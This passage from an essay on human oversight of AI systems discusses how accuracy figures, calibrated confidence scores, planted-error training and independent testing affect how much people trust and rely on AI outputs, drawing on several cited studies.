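A more direct approach is to tell overseers how accurate the model is or how confident it is in each prediction. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy both affected trust substantially, while its confidence in each prediction had little effect.

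A single accuracy figure can mislead when a system does several tasks. For the assistant in the three-task experiment, a label of "60% accurate" would have been correct on average but badly wrong for grammar (30%) and pictures (90%). With separate figures, people would know to check the grammar answers and mostly accept the picture answers. Separate figures might also reduce carry-over between tasks, though the experiment did not test such labels.

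Accuracy figures for each task also have a weakness. Ventura and colleagues note that the accuracy people observe often influences them more than the accuracy they read about. This is reasonable when errors are common, but when errors are rare it can lead people to replace a good estimate with a poor one. For example, a user who reads that an agent errs in 1% of actions and then sees 50 actions without an error may decide that the warning was exaggerated, even though most users would see no errors in 50 actions at that rate.

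Confidence scores go further by giving a separate number for each output. A score is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 80% of the days for which a model forecasts an 80% chance of rain. Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibration matters to people who use such forecasts. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts each and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. They gave a first opinion on each application, saw the model's forecast of repayment and could then revise their opinion. Participants in both experiments learned the outcome each time.

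The original model's probabilities were off by an average of about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans. Calibration cut this to less than 1 point in both cases. Yet people trusted the calibrated model no more than the original, and their decisions followed its forecasts no more closely. They did give significantly lower trust ratings to a version whose forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, so twenty cases were enough for them to recognise a useless model, though not to notice an improvement of this size.

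The researchers then adjusted the calibrated numbers to allow for how people read probabilities. Prospect theory, which describes how people make risky choices, holds that people treat very likely events as less certain than they are and very unlikely ones as more likely. If people respond to "90%" as though it meant 80%, the adjusted model shows 90% when the real chance is 80%. This adjustment made people's decisions follow the forecasts significantly more closely than plain calibration did, but their trust ratings stayed the same.

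This is one of the few remedies with a measured effect on reliance, but it works by showing people incorrect probabilities. Someone who believed the displayed 90% would expect one failure in ten and get two. An official who had to justify a decision in writing would record the wrong probability. The study also measured how closely decisions matched the forecasts, which isn't the same as how good the decisions were, because an overseer ought to depart from a misleading forecast.

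Confidence scores are also only as good as the system's estimates of where it is likely to fail. Nizri and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which the scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not by themselves improve the decisions that people and AI made together. A person can improve those decisions only if they have relevant knowledge that the system lacks.

### Practising on known errors

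Overseers can also practise on planted errors. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained people to run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced some of the aid's rare failures during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards than those who had only heard that failures could happen. Practice changed people's behaviour as well as their opinions, but did not remove the risk that they would follow wrong advice.

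Planted errors also solve part of the rare-failure problem, because they let an employer estimate how many real errors an overseer misses. The number of real errors caught isn't enough to estimate this on its own. Suppose an employer plants 40 wrong recommendations in an official's work over a year, and the official catches 24 of them, or 60%, along with 6 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, those 6 are probably about 60% of the total, so there were about 10 real errors and the official missed about 4.

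The person who invents the planted errors may make them too obvious, and officials will then look better at catching errors than they are. If the planted errors are all of one type, officials may learn to look only for that type. They may also come to think the AI is worse than it is, unless the employer tells them afterwards which errors were planted. The employer also needs a way to withdraw any planted error that officials miss, or the test could harm a real applicant.

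Another approach is to make people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance, though it takes more time. It suits the loan officer better than the user of a coding agent, because someone who can't write the code has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

### Tests by outsiders

An independent tester can collect far more evidence than a user overseeing an agent. If a tester runs an agent through 10,000 tasks and finds 100 errors, the true error rate on such tasks is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. A user who checked ten actions a day would need almost three years to check 10,000. The tester can also compare outputs with correct answers that the user doesn't have, and report results separately for each kind of task.

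Independent results are probably the best way to correct misleading expectations, since they don't depend on whether a person has used good or bad software. They should also affect trust, as stated accuracy did in Rechkemmer and Yin's research, but that research is only indirect evidence about reliance. To test reliance directly, an experiment would have to show some overseers an independent result, others the company's own figure and others nothing, then count how many wrong outputs each group accepted.

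The results also apply only under the tester's conditions. An agent that errs in 1% of test tasks may err in 5% of jobs at a small firm with old and untidy files. Within weeks, a new model may replace the tested one. A low average error rate can also hide a serious weakness. If 1% of applicants have an unusual family situation, a system that gets all of their cases wrong can still be 99% accurate.

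Citizens and jurors have no experience of the system to learn from, so test results may be nearly the only useful evidence they have. Those results can help a citizen decide whether a city should use a system at all. But a system that is right 99.9% of the time may still have been wrong about the defendant, so a juror needs records of what it did in that case. Under Article 26, organisations will have to keep a high-risk system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, but the minimum is only six months, while the Horizon convictions stretched over 16 years.
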